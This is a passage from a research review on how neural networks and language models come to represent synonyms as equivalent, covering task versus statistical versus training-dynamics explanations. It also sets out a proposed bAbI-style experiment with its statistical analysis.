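In *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, Krishnagopal (2026) trained small networks on pictures of a heart that varied in size, rotation and position. Some learned to report the heart's size, others its horizontal position and others its vertical position. The type of picture, the architecture and the length of training stayed the same.

To find out what the hidden layer responded to, Krishnagopal changed one property of the pictures slightly and measured how far the overall pattern of hidden activity moved. For a small change dφ, the squared distance is about

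¼ dφᵀF dφ

where the matrix F contains the sensitivities to each property. In networks trained to report size, size accounted for practically all of the sensitivity. Horizontal position accounted for 72% in the networks that reported it, and vertical position for 73%. Since the pictures were of the same kind throughout, their statistics can't explain why the sensitivity moved. A network that barely responds to position gives similar representations to hearts that differ only in position, so this is a kind of grouping, and it followed the question.

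Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers to answer questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by code names, without showing the networks the cities' coordinates. Networks trained on distances arranged the cities in threads, those trained on angles arranged them on a surface, and those trained on compass directions arranged them in separate clusters. This comparison separates the task from the data less cleanly than Krishnagopal's because, although the cities were the same, each type of question had its own format and the answers were part of the text that the networks learned to predict.

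Park also found that networks trained on the same question differed considerably between seeds. Training on several questions reduced this variation. Networks that had learned two or three questions reached an average CKA similarity of about 0.85 in the later layers, even if they had no question in common. CKA is 1 when two sets of representations are identical except for rotation and overall scale. The random start may therefore influence the groups more when a network learns only one question.

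### Changing the data but not the computation

The opposite approach keeps the task fixed and varies everything else. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two independent features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. Each feature had its own output, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

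The researchers measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. If h is the hidden vector, measured from its average, and ĥ is the best linear prediction of h from the feature's value, the share is

R² = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h‖²

In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues put this share at over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. The features were equally important to the output, so importance can't explain the difference.

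One possible source of the gap between the easy and hard features was the order of learning, because networks learn the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other possible source was that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads the feature over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all the variation due to the hard feature's inputs, the gap disappeared in the networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in those that had learned both at once.

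They also varied how common the features were. One easy and one hard feature were present in half of the examples, and another pair in only 10%. Over 32 seeds, the rarer features explained less of the variation, although the networks again reported all of them perfectly. Part of this difference may come from the measure. If a feature is present in a share p of the examples and shifts the hidden vector by δ, it adds

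p(1 − p) ‖δ‖²

to the total variance. This is 0.25‖δ‖² for a feature present half the time and 0.09‖δ‖² for one present 10% of the time. The rarer feature would therefore explain only about a third as much even if the network shifted its hidden vector equally for both. The distance between two word vectors doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on how often the words occur in the test data.

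The biases differed between architectures. On pictures of single objects, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. Residual networks, which have shortcut connections between layers, favoured shape, even though colour was easier for them too. A rare or complicated word class therefore won't necessarily be weakly represented in a new architecture.

Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, created perfect synonyms by giving every token in a language model's vocabulary a duplicate and choosing between the two with equal probability at each occurrence. The duplicates had the same role and, apart from chance differences, the same frequency and contexts. After training on 1.2 billion tokens, the vectors of a pair had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, with higher values for frequent tokens and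 lower values for rare ones.

Neither the task nor any lasting difference in the text could have kept the two forms in each pair apart, so the remaining explanations are the random start, chance differences in the sample and too few updates to overcome them. The model also needed about 17% more data than one without duplicates to perform equally well, so much, but not all, of what it learned about one form carried over to the other.

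### Changing what the words mean

If a word's meaning changes from one text to the next, a network can't store it in a fixed vector. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences of up to 200 facts such as "ab = c". The facts came from algebraic groups, which are systems with one operation, like adding hours on a clock. They reassigned the elements to 16 symbols for each sequence, so "a" could stand for different elements in different sequences.

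The main model became nearly perfect when it had enough facts to work from, including on systems with eight elements that it had never seen in training. In earlier studies, where each symbol had a fixed meaning, networks had learned vectors whose geometry mirrored the arithmetic. Todd and colleagues found other strategies, which they tested on specially constructed sequences:

| Strategy | Accuracy where it gives the answer |
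|---|---|
| Copy the answer to the same problem | 100% |
| Copy the answer to the reversed problem (from "ba" to "ab") | 99% |
| Recognise an element that leaves others unchanged, like zero in addition | 100% |
| Rule out answers that other facts exclude | 97% |
| Chain several facts together | 60% |

A single attention head did most of the copying. The fixed-meaning networks used for comparison came from other researchers, so they also differed in other ways. The result still suggests a problem for experiments on synonyms. If "went" meant "grabbed" in every second story, a network would have to infer the meaning each time, and we would learn little from its stored word vectors. An experiment that scrambles meanings should therefore scramble them once per run and then keep them fixed.

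In the opposite case, training attaches fixed meanings to word vectors that already have a geometry. *Embodying pre-trained word embeddings through robot actions* (Toyoda, Suzuki and colleagues, 2021) paired a humanoid robot's movements with instructions such as "push red slowly". The vocabulary had eight groups of five synonyms. One group was "slowly", "leisurely", "gradually", "tardily" and "steadily". The word vectors came from word2vec, which had placed opposites such as "slowly" and "fast" close together. The researchers added three layers that could reshape the vectors while the model learned to translate between instructions and actions.

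The reshaped vectors formed groups by synonym, with "slowly" and "fast" clearly apart. For each round of testing, the researchers left one word of every synonym group out of training, and most of these words still joined the right groups. When all three words of an instruction were new, the robot carried out familiar actions correctly 61% of the time, compared with 31% without the extra layers.

The word "olive" caused most of the failures. It belonged with "green", but the robot acted as if it meant "red". Toyoda and colleagues attribute this to the word's original vector, which lay between yellow and green and so ended up near red. The actions had changed how the word vectors were arranged, but the position of a word without actions of its own still depended on what word2vec had learned from text. The study did not pair words with actions at random, which would have shown whether equally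 clear groups form when the original vectors don't already match the actions.

Renaming the inputs can also make two representations look different when they have the same structure. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one transformer on two versions of the board game Othello with the same rules but different names for the squares. The directions that encoded the board in the two versions had an average cosine of 0.03, no better than chance. After the best possible rotation, it was 0.98, compared with a baseline of 0.68 for random directions that were also rotated to match. Comparing word groups between runs avoids this problem, because rotating the whole space leaves the similarities between words unchanged.

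### A proposed experiment on task 6

One could apply both comparisons to task 6 by pairing each story with either "Is Bill in the kitchen?" or "Is Bill holding the football?". The answer to the football question is "yes" if the latest sentence about the football has Bill as its subject and a "grab" verb.

Switching the question changes which verbs matter. The kitchen question depends on movement verbs, while the football question depends on object verbs. "Grabbed" and "dropped" are therefore equivalent for the kitchen question but have opposite effects on the answer to the football question. Asking where the football is would be less useful because the answer depends on both kinds of verb.

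For each seed, the two networks would start from the same weights and train on the same stories in the same order. Any difference between their word groups would then come from the questions and answers.

The stories need more balancing than the original data had. Duneau balanced the productivity stories by answer, number of sentences and number of nouns, but does not mention balancing the verbs. One could use "grabbed", "took" and "got" for picking things up and "dropped", "left" and "discarded" for putting them down. These six verbs have the same circuit shape, unlike "picked up" and "put down". The generator would choose evenly among the six, even if someone then drops an object they never picked up. It would also choose evenly among the four movement verbs and leave out "back".

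*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) describes a related control that replaces the content words in simple stories with others of the same part of speech, preserving word frequencies and the order of parts of speech. In task 6, this could turn "grabbed" into "dropped" and change the answer about the football, so the replacements would have to stay within a task class.

Two further versions of the text would each reintroduce one imbalance:

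- In the "back" version, two of the four movement verbs also occur with "back". This tests the hypothesis that "back" split the movement verbs in Duneau's model.
- In the "rare" version, one "grab" verb and one "drop" verb occur a fifth as often as the others.

A random draw in each run would decide which verbs get this treatment and which three of the six object verbs mean picking up. The verbs' English meanings don't matter, because a network trained from scratch has not learned them. The draw ensures that no verb has the same class, frequency and starting values in all the runs.

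The experiment would train models on each of the six combinations of question and text, with small and large starting weights, with and without weight decay, and with ten seeds per setting, for a total of 6 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 240 runs. Duneau's neural models took under half an hour for 100 epochs, so 240 such runs would take less than 120 hours. The quantum models took about two and a half hours per run, so 60 runs, with ten seeds for each combination, would take about 150 hours.

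Researchers should measure the groups by direct overlap, by question-relative overlap, and by swapping verbs in whole stories and counting the answers that change. They should fix the rule for dividing verbs into groups in advance, so that no one can choose a convenient grouping afterwards.

It also matters when the groups appear. Groups present before the first update can't be due to the answers. In Park's study, the representations barely changed after the first 15% of training, so most measurements should come early. It is also useful to keep a record of the path the representations take, because Krishnagopal found that networks with a more roundabout path changed more in later training, while the distance between the start and end points did not predict this.

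### What each cause predicts

The table gives the predictions for Duneau's type of circuit. "Kitchen" and "football" stand for the two questions.

| Words | If the task causes the groups | If incidental statistics do | If training dynamics do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement verbs | One group for "kitchen"; possibly scattered for "football" | Same groups for both questions; two groups in the "back" version | Groups differ between seeds |
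| "Grab" verbs | Possibly scattered for "kitchen"; one group for "football" | Same groups for both questions; the rare verb stands apart in the "rare" version | Groups differ between seeds |
| "Drop" verbs | Possibly scattered for "kitchen"; one group for "football", away from the "grab" verbs | With the "grab" verbs in balanced text; the rare verb stands apart in the "rare" version | Groups differ between seeds |
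| Objects | Possibly scattered for "kitchen"; more alike for "football" | Alike for both questions | Arrangement differs between seeds |

The prediction that a network will distinguish "grabbed" from "dropped" is almost useless as a test, because any network that answers the football question correctly has to do this. A more informative test is whether it groups "grabbed", "took" and "got" together, since it could answer correctly without doing so.

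The prediction for objects is less certain than the others. The football and the milk have separate wires, so they could share a starting state, as the people do. All objects pass through the same "grabbed" box, and that box is easier to train if they start alike. But a neural version could also learn a box that overwrites the starting state, and then the objects' starting states could stay scattered. In a network with one vector per word and no separate wires, the objects' vectors would have to differ.

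For the kitchen question, one should compare the object verbs with their starting values, because irrelevant words may stay where they started. If the verbs have hardly moved, their scatter is left over from before training. If they have moved but are still scattered, training may have made them harmless to the answer without bringing them together.

Varying the starting scale of the weights and the weight decay helps show how training dynamics affect the groups. Under the merger condition, larger starting weights should leave more synonyms apart. Weight decay should then shrink the differences that no longer affect the output. If the groups change with these settings while accuracy stays the same, the task alone can't explain them.

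The two questions may not be equally difficult, which could distort the comparison. When Lampinen and colleagues compared whole networks, some that had learned the same hard features looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier features of the same inputs. It is safer to compare particular pairs of verbs than whole networks, and to do so at points in training when the networks are equally accurate. A network that never learns to answer one of the questions has to be left out, because its groups can't reflect a task it hasn't learned.

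### Why one run is not enough

Suppose that the four movement verbs form two groups in one run. Each verb can be in group A or group B, which gives 2⁴ = 16 arrangements. Two of these leave a group empty, and the rest come in pairs that differ only in which group is called A. The number of possible splits is therefore

(2⁴ − 2) / 2 = 7

Of the seven ways to split four verbs into two groups, four separate one verb from the other three, and three divide the verbs into pairs. If all seven are equally likely, a split chosen in advance has a 1/7 chance (about 14%) of matching by luck. Even if a hypothesis guarantees the split, a match multiplies its odds relative to luck by only seven.

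A match is weaker evidence if the hypothesis came after the result. Frequency, "back" and starting values might each suggest a different split. With three different splits to choose from, one would match by luck 3/7 of the time, or about 43%.

Ten independent runs are much more informative. The probability of exactly k matches by luck is

C(10, k) (1/7)^k (6/7)^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of ten. One would expect between one and two matches. All ten would match by luck only about once in 282 million experiments.

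The assumption that all splits are equally likely may be wrong, since training might, for example, favour pairs over a single outlier. The random draw in the "back" version makes this assumption unnecessary. If "back" has no effect and the verbs split into pairs, the two verbs that occur with "back" will form one of the pairs a third of the time. If the verbs split three to one, neither group has two verbs, so a match is impossible. The chance of a match is therefore at most 1/3, whatever the probability of each split.

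| Matches in ten runs | Probability by luck if each match has a chance of 1/7 | Probability by luck if each match has a chance of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 16% | 70% |
| At least 4 | 4.3% | 44% |
| At least 5 | 0.8% | 21% |
| At least 6 | 0.1% | 7.7% |
| At least 7 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

So seven matches would be good evidence that "back" affects the groups, even on the more cautious calculation. Fewer matches would not rule out a weaker effect, because if "back" produced the predicted split in half of all runs, a set of ten runs would contain seven or more matches only about 17% of the time.

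Each of the ten seeds should get newly generated stories. If all ten networks were trained on the same stories, they would share the accidents of that sample, such as "travelled" occurring more often in stories with the answer "yes", and a split could appear in every run without having anything to do with "back". Retraining a few seeds on another seed's stories would show how much of the variation comes from the sample and how much from the starting values.

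### Does a new question only bring new statistics?

Changing the question also changes which statistics predict the answer. In balanced stories, "grabbed" and "dropped" each occur equally often with "yes" and "no" when the question is about the kitchen, but when it is about the football, "grabbed" occurs more often with "yes" and "dropped" with "no". A network that only tracked these associations would also regroup its verbs. Keeping the stories fixed therefore rules out explanations based on the text alone, but not those based on how often words occur with each answer.

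Choosing the stories carefully can remove the simplest associations between words and answers. After "Bill dropped the football. Bill grabbed the football", the answer to "Does Bill have the football?" is "yes", and reversing the two sentences changes the answer to "no". If every story has such a partner, word counts can't predict the answer, so a network that still answers correctly must have used the order of the sentences.

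No selection of training stories can remove every association, though. The latest verb used with the football, together with its subject, always predicts the answer, because that is the task's rule. The experiment can separate regularities that hold in every allowed story from those that happen to hold in the training stories, but it can't separate the task from all statistics.

One could test for accidental word groups by planting an association in the training data that the rule doesn't imply. For the kitchen question, the training stories could be chosen so that "grabbed" occurs with "yes" 60% of the time and "took" only 40%, with a random draw deciding which verbs get which share. The verb would still have no effect on the correct answer. Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest that the effect on the groups may be small. If the network separates the two verbs in most runs, but not in runs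 without the planted association, that association must be the cause. Swapping the verbs in new stories would then show whether the separation also affects the network's answers.

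## Do large pretrained models treat synonyms as equivalent?

Language models learn to predict the next token, and for that task almost no two words are equivalent. The correct answer is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and two words belong to different classes if swapping them changes those probabilities in even one context. Swapping "went" and "journeyed" never changes an answer in task 6, but in ordinary text "wrong" is much more likely to follow "went" than "journeyed". A writer who has used "journeyed" once is also more likely to use it again. Schäfer and colleagues created artificial duplicates that were equivalent for prediction, and even these kept different vectors, so it would be surprising for natural synonyms to have identical vectors.

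Pretraining also changes which statistics are incidental to the task. Word frequency is incidental to the rule in task 6, but text prediction has no rule beyond the regularities of text, so training directly rewards a model for tracking frequency and co-occurrence. The task can be distinguished from incidental statistics again only when people use the model for something else. That use may ignore differences between words that mattered for prediction, as task 6 does, or depend on differences that hardly mattered. For a pretrained model, one therefore has to specify the outputs for which two words should be interchangeable.

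### Word groups in an embedding table

Each token enters a transformer as a static embedding, a vector that is the same in every sentence. Later layers turn it into a vector that depends on the surrounding text. The static embeddings could be placeholders, with all the meaning added by later layers. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, an open model with a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens. They sorted the static embeddings into 200 clusters of nearby vectors and inspected each cluster by hand.

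They set aside 74 clusters, most of which contained word parts and symbols, and listed 67 as clear examples of grouping by meaning. Here are five of those, with the words closest to the centre:

| Label | Words |
|---|---|
| Division | split, divided, separated, separating, divide |
| Familial relations | mother, father, dad, parents, mom |
| Body parts | legs, knee, neck, thigh, muscles |
| Maps and directions | northern, southern, region, country, South |
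| Negative and positive terms | frustration, sadness, anxiety, turmoil, excitement |

The embeddings are clearly not placeholders, but the clusters group related words, few of which are synonyms. "Father" and "dad" share a cluster with "mother", and "northern" shares one with "southern". The clusters average about 250 tokens, so the method could hardly have isolated sets of synonyms.

Some tokens that mean exactly the same thing are in different clusters. For example, RoBERTa has one token for "Michael" after a space and another for "Michael" without one, as at the start of a sentence. These two tokens are in separate clusters, and the same is true of the pairs for "John" and "Robert". The difference wouldn't affect the answer to any question about a story, but the two forms occur in different positions in text.

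A weakness of naming clusters by hand is that people can find a theme in many collections of words. Grindrod and Grindrod therefore also compared the clusters with people's ratings of words, such as how pleasant or concrete each word is, and reported positive results overall.

### How co-occurrence shapes the embeddings

Distributional learning would explain such clusters by the contexts that words share. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the arrangement of word vectors from a table of co-occurrences. Its entry for words i and j is

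M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½ [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)])

Here P(i, j) is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their overall probabilities. The entry is positive if the words occur together more often than they would by chance. Models like word2vec learn the table's strongest patterns, which are its top eigenvectors. A word's coordinate along each pattern is its entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value.

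In an invented example, the strongest pattern has an eigenvalue of 1 and entries of ½ for "moved" and "journeyed" and −½ for "grabbed" and "dropped". A weaker pattern, with an eigenvalue of 0.25, has entries of 0.71 for "moved", −0.71 for "journeyed" and 0 for the others. With one-dimensional vectors, "moved" and "journeyed" are both at 0.5. With two-dimensional vectors, they are at (0.5, 0.35) and (0.5, −0.35), and their cosine falls to 0.33. The text is the same in both cases, so whether two synonyms share a vector can depend on how many dimensions the model's vectors have.

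Karkada and colleagues' main examples are words for times and places. How often the names of two months appear together depends mostly on the time between the months. The theory therefore predicts that the months form a circle, and the researchers found this circle in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside a large language model.

They next deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia table. When they represented 25,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order (the researchers left out "May"). The information remained in the months' co-occurrences with other seasonal words. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". Adding a few highly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover their order, but adding the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

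Removing the sentences in which two synonyms appear together may not change how a network groups them, because hundreds of other words still relate to both in the same way. A test of whether co-occurrence causes the grouping would have to change those relations too.

Other papers derive different arrangements from similar statistics. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) explains why differences such as masculine versus feminine appear as consistent directions, by assuming that each attribute of a word affects its co-occurrences independently. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that words co-occur less, on average, the farther apart they are in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, and uses this to explain hierarchical arrangements.

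These theories describe word embeddings, but a language model also adjusts its representations to context. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the circle of months became more regular in later layers. Co-occurrence therefore explains much of the initial arrangement of words in a language model, but less of how the model represents a word in a particular sentence.

### Differences that matter only later

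Predicting the next token well also requires a model to keep track of differences that don't affect the next token yet. Consider a sequence that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. An observer who has seen only "01" knows that the next digit is random and the one after it is 0. After only "10", the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 only 25% of the time. The two beginnings give the same probabilities for the next digit but not for the one after it, so they are not equivalent under the Myhill-Nerode condition with probabilities in place of acceptance.

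A **belief state** is the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the possible hidden states of the process, such as the current position in this pattern. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines the term more generally, as any summary of the text so far that predicts everything that follows as well as the text itself does. It also proposes training transformers to predict their own next hidden state, to encourage them to learn such summaries.

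Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, found evidence of belief states in small transformers trained only to predict the next token. One process used to generate training data produced two random binary digits, then a third that was 1 if exactly one of them was 1. This process has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. The researchers used linear regression to find the part of the hidden activity that best matched the correct beliefs. Distances within this part closely followed distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) but only loosely followed differences in next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

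The regression worked only when it combined the activity of all layers. The final layer alone had lost many of the distinctions, which are not needed to produce the next token. Similarly, two words could look the same in a model's last layer while earlier layers keep them distinct for later use.

The result is stronger evidence that the network separates sequences with different beliefs than that it merges sequences with the same belief. Regression doesn't detect activity unrelated to the beliefs, so two sequences with the same belief could still differ elsewhere in the network.

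Large language models represent beliefs even about processes that first appear in the prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial processes. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the hidden activity contained more information about the beliefs than the next-token probabilities could explain. Inserting the belief from a different sequence shifted the model's prediction towards what that belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not produce that shift.

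Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well. It is still unclear whether the models use the additional information for later predictions. Probes can also find beliefs too easily, since they recovered much of the same structure from sequences in which each letter depended at most on the previous letter.

A model can save a lot of space by keeping separate beliefs about things that vary independently. To track all eight people in task 6 jointly, it would need a probability for each of about 43 million arrangements. If the people move independently, eight numbers per person, or 64 in total, are enough. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers separate beliefs this way. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the finding to processes that influence each other, and shows that one can change a single belief by replacing the activity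 that encodes it.

### Othello boards with the same legal moves

A model may store a distinction without readily using it for a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* using the board game Othello, in which different orders of moves can produce the same board. Two such orders are like synonyms because they allow the same moves from then on.

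Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict moves and then fine-tuned them on 100 new tasks. For each task, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and showed the model 100 labelled examples. Across tasks, a model that groups move sequences by board should always give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board, but not always to two that lead to different boards. They scored the models on both properties, from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect).

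| Transformer | Same board, same label | Different boards told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Not pretrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Pretrained on Othello moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Pretraining did not make the transformer treat equivalent sequences more alike, and it made different boards harder to tell apart. The transformer confused different boards more when they had the same legal moves. The second score, which measures how well the model tells different boards apart, was 0.46 for these boards and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. Four other types of network showed the same gap, which suggests that the models partly group boards by which moves are legal next.

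This seems to conflict with the work on belief states, since boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later. The pretrained transformer's top choice was a legal move 99.9% of the time, so it presumably tracked much more than the current legal moves. But fine-tuning on 100 examples shows which distinctions a model easily applies to a new output, so it can miss others that the model stores. Both results could be right if the new output depends mainly on the last layers, where Shai and colleagues found that such distinctions disappear.

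### Synonyms in robot instructions

Robots provide a practical test, because a synonym in an instruction should lead to the same action. Vision-language-action models combine a pretrained model that processes camera images and text with a second network that generates movements. Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, tested one of these models, GR00T N1.7, in a simulated scene where one instruction asks for the bowl on the stove and another for the bowl on the wooden cabinet. They replaced "stove" or "wooden cabinet" with synonyms that did not appear in the robot's training instructions, or with made-up words.

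| Word in the instruction | Stove: approached the right bowl | Stove: completed | Cabinet: approached the right bowl | Cabinet: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Five synonyms | 95% | 90% | 89% | 68% |
| Three made-up words | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |

The made-up words are an important control because they show that the robot wasn't ignoring the word. The synonyms were nearly equivalent to the original for choosing a bowl, but the cabinet synonyms were not for finishing the task. In 54 of the 81 failures with those synonyms, the robot went to the right bowl and then failed to complete the task. It never went to the wrong bowl.

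In another task, about a bowl in a cabinet drawer, the same five synonyms led to success 96% of the time. In a task about a bowl next to a ramekin, synonyms of "ramekin" succeeded only 13% of the time, while made-up words succeeded 71% of the time. Whether two words are functionally equivalent for this model thus depends on the task and on which part of the behaviour one measures.

Kurihara and Sunamoto also replaced the landmark word's internal vectors before and after the connector, the component that passes information from the pretrained model to the movement network. Inserting the other landmark's vectors before the connector sent the robot to the other bowl in all 100 trials. Inserting them after the connector worked in only 1 of 100, because the information had already spread to other positions. Inserting the original word's vectors before the connector raised completion for the five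 weakest synonyms from 63% to 98%.

Fine-tuning with more varied landmark words largely solved the problem. The researchers added "chest of drawers" as an alternative to "wooden cabinet", along with a few alternatives in two other tasks. Completion for four cabinet synonyms not used in this training rose to 98.5–100% in three runs, compared with 61.5–65% after fine-tuning on the original instructions. Varying the verbs instead made no clear difference. Training only the connector on the varied landmark words worked about as well as training the whole movement network.

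Plausibly, the pretrained part already represented the synonyms similarly enough, but the later stages had adapted to the exact training words. This would be a real-world version of the earlier example in which "kitchen" and "office" have nearly identical vectors and the readout magnifies the difference. Kurihara and Sunamoto do not establish where the failure originates, and their evidence comes from one model and mostly from furniture words.

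*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared synonyms with other changes to the instruction in GR00T N1.7 and a second model, π0.5. It measured how much each change altered the movement network's hidden activity, and how much that activity affected the predicted movement. In GR00T, replacing words with synonyms altered the activity least, and removing the instruction altered it most.

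Reversing a direction word, such as changing "left" to "right", barely altered GR00T's activity but had some of the largest effects on its movements. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that direction words have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts.

Replacing a noun with a synonym had only a small effect on GR00T's predicted movements, but so did naming an object that wasn't in the scene. Insensitivity to a synonym can therefore mean that the model makes little use of the noun. Wulff and Cangelosi compared predictions with recorded demonstrations and did not let the robot act on the changed instructions, so their results don't show whether it would have completed the tasks.

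### A new word and its unlikely synonyms

Two words that seem unrelated to people can also have similar effects on a model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new tokens to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open language model, and trained only the new vectors. One token appeared in requests of the form "Give me a … answer", always followed by a one-sentence answer. After training, the token had nearly the full intended effect.

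The researchers then asked the model for synonyms of the new token, and one it gave was "lack". When they requested "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. The word also shortened answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

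They repeated the procedure for other behaviours. The percentages below show how far each suggested synonym moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples.

| Behaviour | Starting word for the new vector | Suggested synonyms and their effect |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | accurate | statement 86%, text 60%, declaration 51%, record 0% |
| Short answers | accurate | identical 57%, precise 48%, exact 36%, accurate 27% |
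| Long answers | accurate | lengthy 13%, extensive 11%, prolific 4%, detailed −6% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | single 5%, solitary 2%, lone 1%, isolated 1% |
| Wrong answers | single | tiny 24%, small 14%, little 14%, mini 14% |

A word's meaning to humans poorly predicted how it would change answer length. "Identical" made answers much shorter, while "lengthy" made them only slightly longer. Not every odd word in this position shortens the answer, since "record" did not.

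The suggested synonyms also seem to contain traces of the tokens' starting values. The token for frequent use of "like" started from the vector for "single", and the model listed "solitary", "lone" and "isolated" as its synonyms. The token had the full intended effect, but those words had almost none. The token for short answers started from "accurate", and its suggested synonyms include "exact" and "precise". Training apparently gave these vectors a new function without removing all signs of their old meaning.

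Even "statement" and the new token are similar only in one type of request and by one measure, the number of sentences, which is much weaker than functional equivalence.

### What carries over from small models

Word-swap tests work on models of any size, but they can't be exhaustive for a large language model because nobody can list every context in which "journeyed" might appear. Even if 250 swaps changed no outcomes, swaps could still change the outcome about 1% of the time.

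The theory of merging carries over less directly, because it requires words to have identical correct outputs, and synonyms in natural text rarely do. Van Rossem and Saxe had mixed evidence that their formula applies to transformers. If it did apply, it would predict small but nonzero distances between many synonyms.

Word groups are harder to explain in a fine-tuned network than in one trained from scratch, because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained vectors. If "went" and "journeyed" are close together in a language model fine-tuned on task 6, they may have been just as close beforehand, so the new task may have contributed nothing. In the GR00T model that Kurihara and Sunamoto tested, the pretrained part stayed frozen during the final round of robot training, so that round can't have created any word groups in that part.

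The experiment with the kitchen and football questions would still work on a pretrained model if researchers measured how fine-tuning changed the distances between verbs. Pretraining has probably placed "grabbed" and "took" close together already, so the football question might barely bring them closer. Randomly assigning new words to the two classes would avoid this problem if their initial vectors were unrelated to their roles.
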